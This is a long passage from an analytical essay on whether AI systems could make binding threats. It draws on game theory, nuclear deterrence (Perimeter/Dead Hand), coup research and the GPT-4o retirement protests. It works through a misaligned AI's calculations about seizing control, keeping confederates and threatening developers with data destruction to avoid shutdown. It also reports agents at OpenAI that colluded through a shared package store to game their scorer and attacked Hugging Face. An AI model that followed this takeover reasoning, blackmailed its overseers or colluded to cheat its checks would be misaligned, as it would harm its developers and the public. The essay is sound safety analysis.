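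Models can also act as if they fear an audience. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), models played people in debates and gave both a public position and an off-the-record one. In a dispute over when to submit a research paper, a model playing an academic wrote that it had "conceded publicly to protect my tenure prospects". The model had no job to lose, but it behaved as a person with that role and audience might. A misaligned AI that had learned this habit could keep it even when no one had any power over it.

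All of these experiments concern opinions. The closest test of public commitments is *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which three leading models played six repeated games. In each round, a model made a private plan, announced to the other players what it would do, and then acted. When a model broke its word, it had usually planned to do so before the announcement. In the games with the most deception, this was true in more than 90% of cases. The announcement evidently didn't make those models follow through. Under lock-in, a model that had privately planned to break its word would keep it because of the announcement.

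Shi and colleagues also found that some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break its word almost every time in another. Any tendency to keep public commitments therefore seems to depend heavily on the situation, so a developer couldn't assume that a model that kept its promises in testing would carry out its threats elsewhere.

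## Can a machine commit itself to a threat without an audience?

An audience commits a leader to a threat by punishing the leader for backing down, but a threat can also be made binding by removing the ability to back down. In Schelling's example, a driver in a game of chicken throws his steering wheel out of the window so that he can no longer swerve. An AI that isn't bound by its own announcements could still make a believable threat if it could remove its own ability to back down. Governments have tried something similar with nuclear weapons.

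### Machines that retaliate

A government that threatens a nuclear-armed rival is hard to believe, because carrying out the threat would probably get its own country destroyed. Schelling's answer was a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government deliberately raises the risk of a war that neither side would choose. A machine that launches by itself goes further, because no person decides whether to carry out the threat. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a Soviet doomsday machine goes off automatically after a nuclear attack, and nobody can stop it.

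The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for launching nuclear missiles called Perimeter, often known in the West as Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, described it from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff would send a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If the station's equipment then detected nuclear explosions nearby and lost contact with the general staff, it would assemble a launch order and transmit it to special rockets up to 600 miles away. Those rockets would broadcast the order over the missile fields for about half an hour, and the missiles would fire without any action by their crews.

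Accounts differ on how much Perimeter left to people. Blair wrote that a small team only had to carry out some mechanical procedures. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, in a radio interview published by KPBS (2009), said the system would give a junior official in a bunker the ability to launch. On Thompson's account, Perimeter moved the launch decision to that official, who could still refuse, instead of removing it.

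The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret. A character in *Dr. Strangelove* points out that a doomsday machine is useless if nobody knows about it, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) applied that line to Perimeter. Thompson offered two explanations besides habitual secrecy. If the Americans had known about the system, they might have found a way to disable or trick it. Perimeter was also meant to restrain the Soviet leadership. A leader who sees a missile warning has perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to launch before he is killed. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can wait to find out whether the warning is false.

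Perimeter has since become a public threat. Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei* reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty, and that Dmitry Medvedev, a senior security official, invoked it in August 2025.

### A survey on automated nuclear threats

Perimeter was designed to answer a nuclear attack. A government could also program an automated system to protect a conquest by launching if anyone intervenes. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether people would find such a threat more believable than one a leader would have to carry out himself.

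Three experiments in Britain surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. All participants read a scenario in which Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, had invaded Estonia in 2030. In it, Putin publicly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

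In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order to his military. In the automated version, Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or deployment of strike aircraft, and intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was on. In the first experiment, this version also stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz left this out of the other two experiments because a real system might include an override.

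Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Willingness to concede | Higher | Slightly higher, but possibly by chance | 9 points higher |
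| Perceived chance of a launch by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear change |

In the first experiment, the share strongly opposed to crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%, but between 42% and 47% supported crossing it in each version. Automation did not clearly change how threatening respondents found Russia, or how much they supported military spending or nuclear disarmament.

It is puzzling that the politicians became more willing to concede without finding the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. The politicians may also have thought that a retreat from an unprecedented automated threat would be easier to justify to voters. If so, automation worked partly by lowering the audience cost on the British side.

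The public's fear of accidents also complicates the result. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that this fear could help the side making the threat by making the target more anxious to avoid disaster. But respondents thought an accidental launch was possible even if NATO stayed out. In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived danger of staying out by about as much as the danger of intervening. It would therefore have given a respondent who compared the two no added safety reason to concede, unless they expected Russia to switch the system off once it had won.

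The experiments also took for granted the hardest step for a real government, proving that its system exists and is switched on. They tested only one invented crisis. Both versions of it contained an explicit threat backed by intelligence, so the results show only what automation adds to an already strong threat. The politicians read both versions, which made a small sample more informative but may have drawn their attention to the difference.

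### Automating the signal instead of the attack

A machine can help a government show resolve without launching anything. An algorithm could apply the pre-set signalling rule that Sawada and colleagues propose, by assessing the government's resolve and then taking the matching costly step. For instance, it could issue warnings that set off expensive preparations, or use up ammunition and equipment without hurting anyone. The leader would still decide whether to fight.

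This avoids the main danger of an automatic launch, since a false alarm would waste money instead of starting a war. But the algorithm has to measure resolve accurately, and a government that cares little about a dispute would want to feed it misleading information. The arrangement therefore works only if rivals believe the government can't tamper with the inputs.

### Programs that read each other

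In all these cases a human leader uses a machine to bind himself. An AI system might be able to bind itself directly, because its behaviour depends on code and data that another program could inspect.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that programs can cooperate by reading each other's text. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to let the other use some private disk space. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both share than if both refuse. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round two self-interested players refuse. Now suppose each programmer submits a program to make the decision, and both submit one that shares if the other program is identical to it and otherwise refuses. Both programs share. A programmer who submitted anything else would be refused and end up worse off, so neither has a reason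 to change.

The same method can enforce a threat. In a hypothetical game of chicken, two AIs want the same prize, and each can stand firm or yield.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 50 each | A gets 20, B gets 80 |
| **A stands firm** | A gets 80, B gets 20 | They fight and get 0 each |

If neither can commit itself and both use the same strategy, each stands firm 60% of the time. They fight 36% of the time, and each gets an average of 32. If both instead run a program that yields to an identical program and stands firm against any other, each gets 50. If A switches to a different program, B stands firm and A gets at most 20.

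B's program will stand firm even if A does too, which leaves B with 0 instead of the 20 it would have got by yielding. A leader in that position might yield if no audience were there to stop him, but B's program will follow its instructions without one.

Tennenholtz's version is fragile, because a program with one extra space in its text no longer matches. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, studied programs that run their opponent's program to see what it does, so that two programs that act the same are treated the same. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a program that instead cooperates only if it can find a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Earlier researchers proved that two such programs cooperate if the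 permitted proofs are long enough, even though each seems to be stuck waiting for the other.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. In the chicken example that minimum is 20, so the programs could enforce an 80–20 split as easily as an even one, and each AI would prefer to be the one that gets 80.

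### Racing to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this could push AIs to commit themselves too soon. He considered agents that care only about the future consequences of their actions. Such an agent gives in to a believable threat when resisting would cost more, and makes threats when it expects others to give in. If A rewrites itself so that it always stands firm, and B learns this before choosing, B yields and A gets 80. B has the same incentive, so each wants to commit before the other does.

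Suppose each must decide, before seeing the other's program, whether to lock itself in or wait. If only one locks itself in, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both wait, they can use matching programs and get 50 each. If both lock themselves in, they fight and get nothing. These are the same payoffs they started with, so each locks itself in 60% of the time and they still fight 36% of the time. The ability to commit has only moved the game of chicken to an earlier stage. Two leaders who make incompatible public demands at the same moment face the same problem.

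Kokotajlo expected that the race would make agents commit before they had thought carefully. In his example, two AIs separately decide to punish anyone who bullies them, but use different formulas for a fair division. Suppose A's formula entitles it to 55 out of 100 and B's entitles it to 52. When they meet, each treats the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war even though their demands exceed the total by only 7.

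Kokotajlo gave several reasons why AIs might be worse than people at avoiding harmful threats. An AI could make a lasting commitment by changing its code, which people can't do. Some AIs might also be hard to retaliate against, and so have less reason to avoid making threats. He mentioned a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and asked how badly that would have gone if she could have bound herself to do it.

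The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that only foolish agents would be drawn into such a race. Suppose two players can share $10 and one announces he will accept no less than $6. Yudkowsky would accept that demand slightly less than five times in six, so it would earn slightly less on average than the $5 from a fair split. In the chicken example, B could yield to a locked-in A slightly less than five times in eight. A would then average just under 50 and would do as well by waiting.

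This policy also makes honest disagreements about fairness less damaging. If A sincerely believes that it deserves $6, the two players fail to agree about one time in six, whereas under a rigid rule they would fail every time. But the policy deters only opponents that know about it in advance. When an opponent commits anyway, B averages about 12 instead of the 20 it would get by always yielding.

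Another commenter, who had worked on the problem since 2009, doubted that anyone knew how to extend Yudkowsky's reasoning to other situations, and Yudkowsky agreed that he had no general method. Kokotajlo accepted that rational agents would probably handle such cases safely, but wasn't confident that the AIs people build would be rational in that sense. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, proposed that each side should avoid modelling the other until it has made its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

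The race is still a thought experiment. Its importance depends on whether AIs can make commitments that others can see.

### Can anyone check the commitment?

A commitment written into code gives a program no bargaining power if nobody can read it. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that have only partial information about each other. If a program has no information about its opponent, the players are back in the original game. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation.

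Tennenholtz's program is a few lines long, while a large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. People can't yet read a model's intentions from its weights. They can check whether two files are identical, but that doesn't tell them what either model will do. They can also run a model through a simulated crisis many times, but a system that recognised the test could behave differently in a real one. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical. Even readable code doesn't guarantee honesty. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that could read each other's code, and some of the strategies that emerged were deceptive.

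If others can't check whether a commitment is real, bluffers will claim to have made one. Suppose an AI tells its developers that it has arranged for their records to be destroyed unless they leave it running, and that it can no longer cancel the arrangement. If the developers rate the harm of losing the records at 100 and the harm of giving in at 30, they should give in only if they think the claim is more than 30% likely to be true. If one in five systems that make this claim has really bound itself, they will refuse every time. Four times in five nothing happens, and the fifth time they lose the records and the AI is shut down anyway.

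Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that a threat can work without being fully believed. In the example, the developers would give in if two claims in five were true. But they would be giving in to the bluffers too, which would encourage more bluffing until the claims were no longer worth believing. Schwartz and Horowitz see the same incentive to bluff for governments. Governments would also be unwilling to prove a claim by sharing their launch system's source code, in case an enemy found a weakness in it.

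If a misaligned AI revealed that its own weights committed it to a threat, its developers would have reason to retrain it. It would therefore have to place the commitment somewhere they couldn't reach, while still giving them enough evidence to believe in it. That evidence might show them how to disable the commitment, which is one reason the Soviet government gave no details of Perimeter, its semi-automatic nuclear retaliation system.

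Hardware could make some commitments visible. A secure chip can certify which program it is running, and if that program is short, both sides can read it and know what it will do. The commitment would then depend on the program rather than on the AI's intentions. This could work well when the program controls something simple, such as a payment. It works less well for threats because the chip's owner, usually the AI's developer or a cloud company, can usually switch it off.

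Outsiders can establish that Russia has a command bunker in the Urals linked to its Perimeter nuclear retaliation system, but they still can't tell whether a person has to approve a launch. Three media organisations published documents about the bunker in September 2026, and The Insider reported that Russia had greatly expanded and modernised it (*Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system*, 2026). According to Khodorkovsky, one of the system's developers says that it can now act without a final human decision once someone has activated it in the right mode (*Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, 2026). Podvig argues that Russia never deactivated the system and that nothing in the evidence suggests the upgrade changed its basic principles (*Is the Dead Hand back?*, 2026).

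Institutions might bind an AI better than hardware. For example, an AI could leave a deposit with a bank that would pay it out if the AI broke an agreement. This resembles the bet in Schelling's house sale. It suits promises better than threats, because a bank or court that might hold an AI to a promise would have no reason to help the AI carry out blackmail.

Some commitments may need checking only afterwards, an approach that Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) explore in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. This is easier than checking beforehand, because an AI's actions are usually clearer than its intentions. But it can't force the AI to keep a commitment, so the AI must also have something to lose if others find that it didn't.

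## Could human allies become an audience for an AI?

Human allies could give an AI computing power, let it into systems it could not reach alone, or keep quiet about what it is doing. An AI that depends on this help would lose it if they turned against it. If they would also punish the AI for abandoning a commitment, they could act as its audience, as voters do for a leader.

An AI's human audience could include conspirators, who know that the AI has its own goals and help it anyway; would-be rulers, who believe they are using the AI to seize power for themselves; and attached users, who just don't want the developer to take the model away. Only attached users have acted in large enough numbers for researchers to study, so the case for the other two rests on argument and on the history of human coups.

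### What a conspirator could do

Suppose an engineer at an AI company helps a model copy itself to outside servers. He pays for the servers and hides the traffic. He could also lock the model out or report it without anyone's agreement, and either would be a setback for the model.

It is much less clear that a human ally would want to punish a retreat. If the AI had promised him an attack in March and gave up the plan in February, he might be furious, because he had risked prison for it. But he would also be safer, and reporting the AI would expose his own involvement.

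The greater danger to the AI is that its confederates confess once the plan is over, each hoping to get leniency by talking first. In the earlier example, a system that had begun copying itself did better to continue if the chance of discovery after stopping was above two thirds. Suppose each confederate has a 25% chance of confessing if the AI stops. With three confederates, the chance that at least one confesses is 58%, so the AI does better to stop. With four, the chance is 68%, so the AI does better to continue.

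Most of that pressure isn't an audience cost, because the confederates would confess to protect themselves whether or not the AI had promised them anything. But if anger at a broken promise raised each person's chance of confessing from 25% to 35%, the chance that at least one of three confederates would confess would rise from 58% to 73%. Those 15 points would be an audience cost, and here they would be enough to lock the AI in. Nobody knows whether real confederates would react that way.

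### How long would an AI need them?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use AI to take over a country. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. If AI could do their jobs, a leader could seize power without their support, and could later replace even his closest allies.

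The argument is about human leaders, but it also applies to an AI acting for itself. People can punish the AI only while it needs them. A human ally who understands this is like a declining state, because he has the most influence at the start and the AI can't credibly promise to look after him later. He has reason to demand his reward early, or to betray the AI before it stops needing him.

An AI might not need many active supporters. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggested that a coup could succeed if 10% of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. The same could hold for people, most of whom would only have to stand aside.

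### Allies who want to be on the winning side

Research on human coups suggests that allies care more about who is going to win than about whether the leader has kept his word. The political scientist Naunihal Singh makes this argument in *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on 300 hours of interviews and a statistical analysis of 471 coup attempts, according to the Naval War College's *Naunihal Singh*. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer tries to join the side he expects most others to join. Ghanaian officers told him their politics had little to do with which side they chose, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach's (2017) review of the book.

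Suppose an officer gains 10 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 50 by joining one that fails, and gets 0 by staying out. He should join only if he thinks the chance of success is above five in six, or about 83%. At 90%, joining is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4. If the leader hesitates and the officer's estimate falls to 80%, joining is worth −2, so he deserts. When others see him leave, their estimates fall too.

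Something similar happened in Japan in February 1936. Junior officers leading more than a thousand soldiers killed several political and military leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo, but then stalled. Sympathetic senior generals withdrew their support, and the army turned against the rebels over the third and fourth days.

Desertion of this kind hurts a leader who hesitates after starting a coup, so it resembles an audience cost. But the allies are responding to the odds, not to a broken commitment. They stay with a leader who seems certain to win and leave one who looks beaten, whether or not the leader has kept every promise. A leader who calls off the coup no longer needs their support and needs them only to keep quiet about it.

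Singh's theory has limits. Seven of his eight case studies come from Ghana. Turkish plotters followed the theory in 2016 by seizing a state television station, but the president reached the public through a phone call to another channel, and crowds came out against the coup. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, suggested that plotters may be able to spread a convincing message only if the government is already unpopular.

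Orbach's main objection is that beliefs matter more than Singh allows. The Japanese coup collapsed largely because the emperor, whom even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to suppress it. Beliefs could also matter among an AI's allies, because those who believed in its cause might see a retreat as a betrayal. They would be closer to a real audience than allies who only want to back the winner.

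### Why plotters act early

Plotters may also rush into action because they fear discovery. Turkish officers planned to start a coup at 4 a.m. on 16 July 2016. The intelligence service learned of the plot on the afternoon of the 15th, and the officers gave the order at about 9.30 that evening (Tol, Mainzer and Ekmekci, *Unpacking Turkey's Failed Coup*, 2016). Al-Monitor (2016) reported that they chose to bring the operation forward rather than abort it. The CDA Institute's *Vimy Paper 37* (2022) describes the early start as the most important reason the coup failed.

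Tol and her co-authors also mention an unconfirmed theory that the plotters had already chosen an earlier date because they expected a purge at a military council on 1 August. If so, they had the same motive as a state that starts a preventive war or an AI that expects its developers to retrain it.

The Turkish plotters probably expected arrest whether they went ahead or not, so they had little to lose by trying, like a leader who gambles on a losing war to survive. They had made no public threat, so they weren't trying to avoid punishment for breaking one.

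Human allies could make an AI less patient for the same reason. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of seizing control now and would have a 50% chance in a year, but no chance if it is discovered before then. Each human ally has a 2% chance per month of exposing it.

| Confederates | Chance that the secret lasts a year | Chance of success if the AI waits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| One | 78% | 39% |
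| Two | 62% | 31% |
| Three | 48% | 24% |

With three human allies, the AI does better to act at once, even if it has promised them nothing and they would forgive it for giving up. This pressure would end only if the AI believed it could survive being found out. A developer couldn't remove it by offering the AI a dignified excuse to back down, as a rival might for a human leader.

### People who think the AI works for them

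Forethought's researchers think the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup are the heads of leading AI companies, heads of state and military officials. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed the chance that a company's chief executive would use AI to become a dictator, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. Their guesses, which weren't calculated from data, ranged from 2% to 20%.

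Such a person could unknowingly rely on a misaligned AI that was only pretending to serve him. Forethought's researchers think such a coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. They expect few people to attempt one with an obviously misaligned AI, so the AI would have to hide its goals from the person who might otherwise hold it to them.

The would-be ruler could still see whether the AI kept its promises to him. Suppose a president orders it to take control of the army's drones, and it agrees but then stops because it thinks the attempt will fail. He would see a tool that doesn't work, and he could replace it or have it retrained. He might do the same if it had refused from the start. He would have more reason for anger if it stopped halfway and left him to face a treason charge, but by then he might have lost the power to do anything about it.

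A human leader allied with an AI could also bring his own audience costs into the conflict. If he had publicly sworn to crush his opponents, his generals might abandon him for backing down, so he would press the AI to continue. A misaligned AI that wanted the conflict could encourage him to make such a threat. It would benefit from his commitment while remaining free to back down itself. This is conjecture, but it requires only an ordinary human audience and a leader who takes an AI's advice.

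### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

The largest public defence of an AI model so far began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5. Thousands of users protested within hours, many using the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, often as a friend or companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. Many people also objected to losing the right to choose. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of what active protesters felt than of how many users agreed with them.

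On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model the previous August because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. According to OpenAI (2026), it had since improved the personality of its newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The protests resumed. A petition on Change.org had over 13,000 signatures by 2 February, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported, and razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o* gave a higher count after the retirement. Another petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, had 1,196 signatures and asked for an option to keep using the model indefinitely. A third, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), asked OpenAI to release the model as open source, citing a promise by its rival Anthropic to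 preserve its models' weights and interview models before retiring them.

The #keep4o campaigners also began to present themselves as an organisation. In their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), they called themselves "a global coalition of AI users and developers" and accused OpenAI of breaking public promises about how long the model would last and how much notice the company would give.

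OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on schedule, though developers could still use versions of it through the company's paid programming interface. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own replacements.

The company gave way in August but not in February, perhaps because by February it had better replacements and fewer people were using the old model. It had also given about two weeks' notice. By then it faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits in its announcement.

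### Whom did the users punish?

The users directed their anger at OpenAI, not at GPT-4o. The model had made no threat that it could back down from. The campaigners complained about promises that OpenAI had broken, so the company faced something like an audience cost. Those broken promises explain only part of the protest, because many users would have objected to losing the model even if OpenAI had promised nothing.

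Broader evidence likewise shows users making demands of a company about its service. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that users also discussed how the model's behaviour had changed and how OpenAI had managed it. One complaint was about a system that could move a sensitive conversation to a different model from the one the user had chosen.

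If a popular model publicly vowed to resist being shut down and then gave in, its users would probably grieve for it and blame the developer. They would have opposed the shutdown with or without the vow, so they would be a constituency with a firm preference, not an audience that would punish the model for breaking its word. If the model carried out its threat and hurt people, many users might well abandon it. Nobody has tested either reaction, although a survey experiment like those on presidents could easily do so.

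Users can at least coordinate a protest. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh doubted that a coup could be organised on social media, because a commander who reads a tweet can't tell how many other soldiers have seen it. A customer who joins a protest too early risks far less than a soldier who joins a coup too early, so a hashtag may be enough to organise users.

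A loyal public could also affect how dangerous an AI is without holding it to a threat. A researcher quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) warned that a model tuned for emotional connection can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If a developer found such a model unsafe, its users' resistance could delay its withdrawal. On the other hand, a misaligned model that expected its users to protect it would have less reason to act early. The GPT-4o campaigns support the first effect better than the second, because users delayed the model's retirement by about six months, but their campaigns don't show what the model expected.

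### How many of the conditions do allies meet?

The table applies the six conditions for an audience cost to each kind of ally. Only the entries for users are based on recorded behaviour, and even there, how users would react if the AI backed down is a guess.

| Condition | Conspirators | Would-be rulers | Attached users |
|---|---|---|---|
| They see the commitment and the retreat | Yes, if the AI tells them its plans | Only promises made to them | Only if both are public |
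| They want to punish the retreat itself | Doubtful, except for true believers | Perhaps, if it leaves them exposed | Probably not |
| They have the means | Servers, access and silence | Access, retraining and replacement | Subscriptions and publicity, which mainly hurt the developer |
| They can coordinate | Yes, since one person can act alone | Yes, for the same reason | Partly |
| The AI minds | Yes, while it needs them | Yes, while it needs them | Only if it values their protection |
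| The adversary knows | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

Among an AI's human allies, conspirators come closest to being able to lock it into a commitment, because they can hurt it badly without anyone's help. But the AI's opponents probably wouldn't know about them, and a hidden audience makes a fight more likely. The AI could reveal its allies to make its threats credible, but the developer would then know whom to dismiss.

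## Could copies of an AI act as an audience for one another?

An AI could have an audience without any human on its side if its copies, the other running instances of the same model, would punish it for abandoning a shared commitment. A developer can dismiss an employee who is helping an AI, but separating the AI from its copies is harder, because a company may run thousands of them at once and want them to work together.

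### Why copies might forgive a retreat

Shulman (2010) in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* imagined software that reproduces a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. Because such minds would be easy to copy, he expected competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. His talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

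Copies of one saved mind start with the same motives. Experience might later make their motives diverge, so Shulman suggested that members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies. Such a group could cooperate without a legal system to enforce it. For example, its members could all refrain from copying themselves too often, which would keep up the price of their work.

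Copies of an AI that share one goal wouldn't need an audience, just as they wouldn't need courts. Suppose a hundred such copies are preparing to seize control, and one discovers that the attempt will probably fail. As in the earlier example of a system that had begun copying itself, stopping is worth 60 to their goal and continuing is worth 20 on average. If the copy stops, the other 99 should be pleased, because they value the outcome exactly as it does. If they deleted it as punishment, they would lose a useful member and gain nothing.

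The copies might still want an audience to make their threats more believable. They could agree beforehand to delete any copy that gave way. But once a copy had given way to a rival, deleting it would only harm their own goal. Ashworth and Ramsay's voters have the same problem when they have to remove a leader who has served them well. A rival who knew that the copies shared a goal would expect them to spare the copy that gave way.

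Even without facing an audience cost, such a group could be readier to fight than any human state. Shulman described two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where a first strike would destroy the victim but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. If the attackers were people who care about their own survival, each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its lost members using the spoils of the war, so to its members the loss would be no worse than routine deletion.

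### Why copies might hold each other to a plan

Real copies may not fully share a goal. Two instances of a model have the same weights, but one may have instructions to test a program and the other to write a report. If each cares mainly about its own task, they will cooperate only while it benefits both. If one promises help and then withdraws it, the other loses something and has a reason to refuse help next time.

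Suppose a copy has promised to work on a joint project with other copies, but could gain 10 points on its own task by dropping out. The others share tools with it that are worth 15 points, and they stop sharing with any copy that breaks a promise. The copy is then better off staying. The 15 points it would lose by leaving are an audience cost in the strict sense, because the others would keep sharing with a copy that had never made a promise.

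A copy can also feel unable to withdraw even when nobody would punish it. Suppose ten copies are carrying out a plan whose success is worth 200 to a goal they all share. If all ten continue, the plan has a 25% chance of success, so it is worth 50 on average. If one drops out, the chance falls to 20% and the average value to 40. If all ten stop before anyone notices, the result is worth 60. A copy that expects the other nine to continue will continue too, because 50 is better than 40, even though every copy would prefer that they all stop. Similar momentum builds in a coup when officers join because they expect others to join.

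Copies may escape this trap because they think alike. If all ten have the same information and reason the same way, each can expect the others to do whatever it does, so the only choice is between 60 and 50, and they stop. Thinking alike could also start an attack, if many copies independently concluded that it was a good idea. Researchers call this correlated choice, and it requires no messages between the copies.

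| What keeps a copy going | Why it continues | Would a promise of forgiveness change its mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | The others would penalise it for breaking its word | Yes |
| Momentum | The others will continue anyway, and dropping out would hurt the plan | No |
| Correlated choice | The same reasoning leads every copy to continue | No |

An audience cost requires punishment, which becomes more likely as group members' goals diverge. Shulman described how two superorganisms that distrusted each other might enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams, with each inspector able to report violations independently. Two different AI systems allied against their developers might monitor each other in the same way, and would have more reason to do so than copies of a single system.

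### How OpenAI's agents came to act together

The best observation so far of a large group of copies comes from July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that an unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

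OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages.

The habit had begun earlier. In its own technical report, OpenAI traced it to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking others to upload a file it needed. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI was still training the research model then.

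On 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Agents with impossible tasks would all benefit from a general method of tricking the program that would score them. They had already worked out how to calculate the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, became the main organiser. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with it.

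The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. On 11 July an agent showed the others a working way to read files on the company's servers. About 20% of the agents on the board were then involved in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined, most of them quickly. In all, about 700 agents took part.

METR had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

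| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents that joined the attack seem to have done so because they expected it to be useful. None of the categories covers fear of what other agents would do to a copy that stayed out. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully, though, and agents may not write down every motive.

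Some agents also took the others' participation as a reason to continue. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents also showed signs of correlated choice. Two of them independently invented personal mailboxes on the board, about five hours apart. Agents often understood terse messages that would baffle outsiders, which METR suggests may be because they were instances of the same or similar models. But imitation also played a large part. A third agent copied the mailbox idea from another's inbox, and the attack spread only after one agent had shown that it could work.

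### Did the agents hold each other to their promises?

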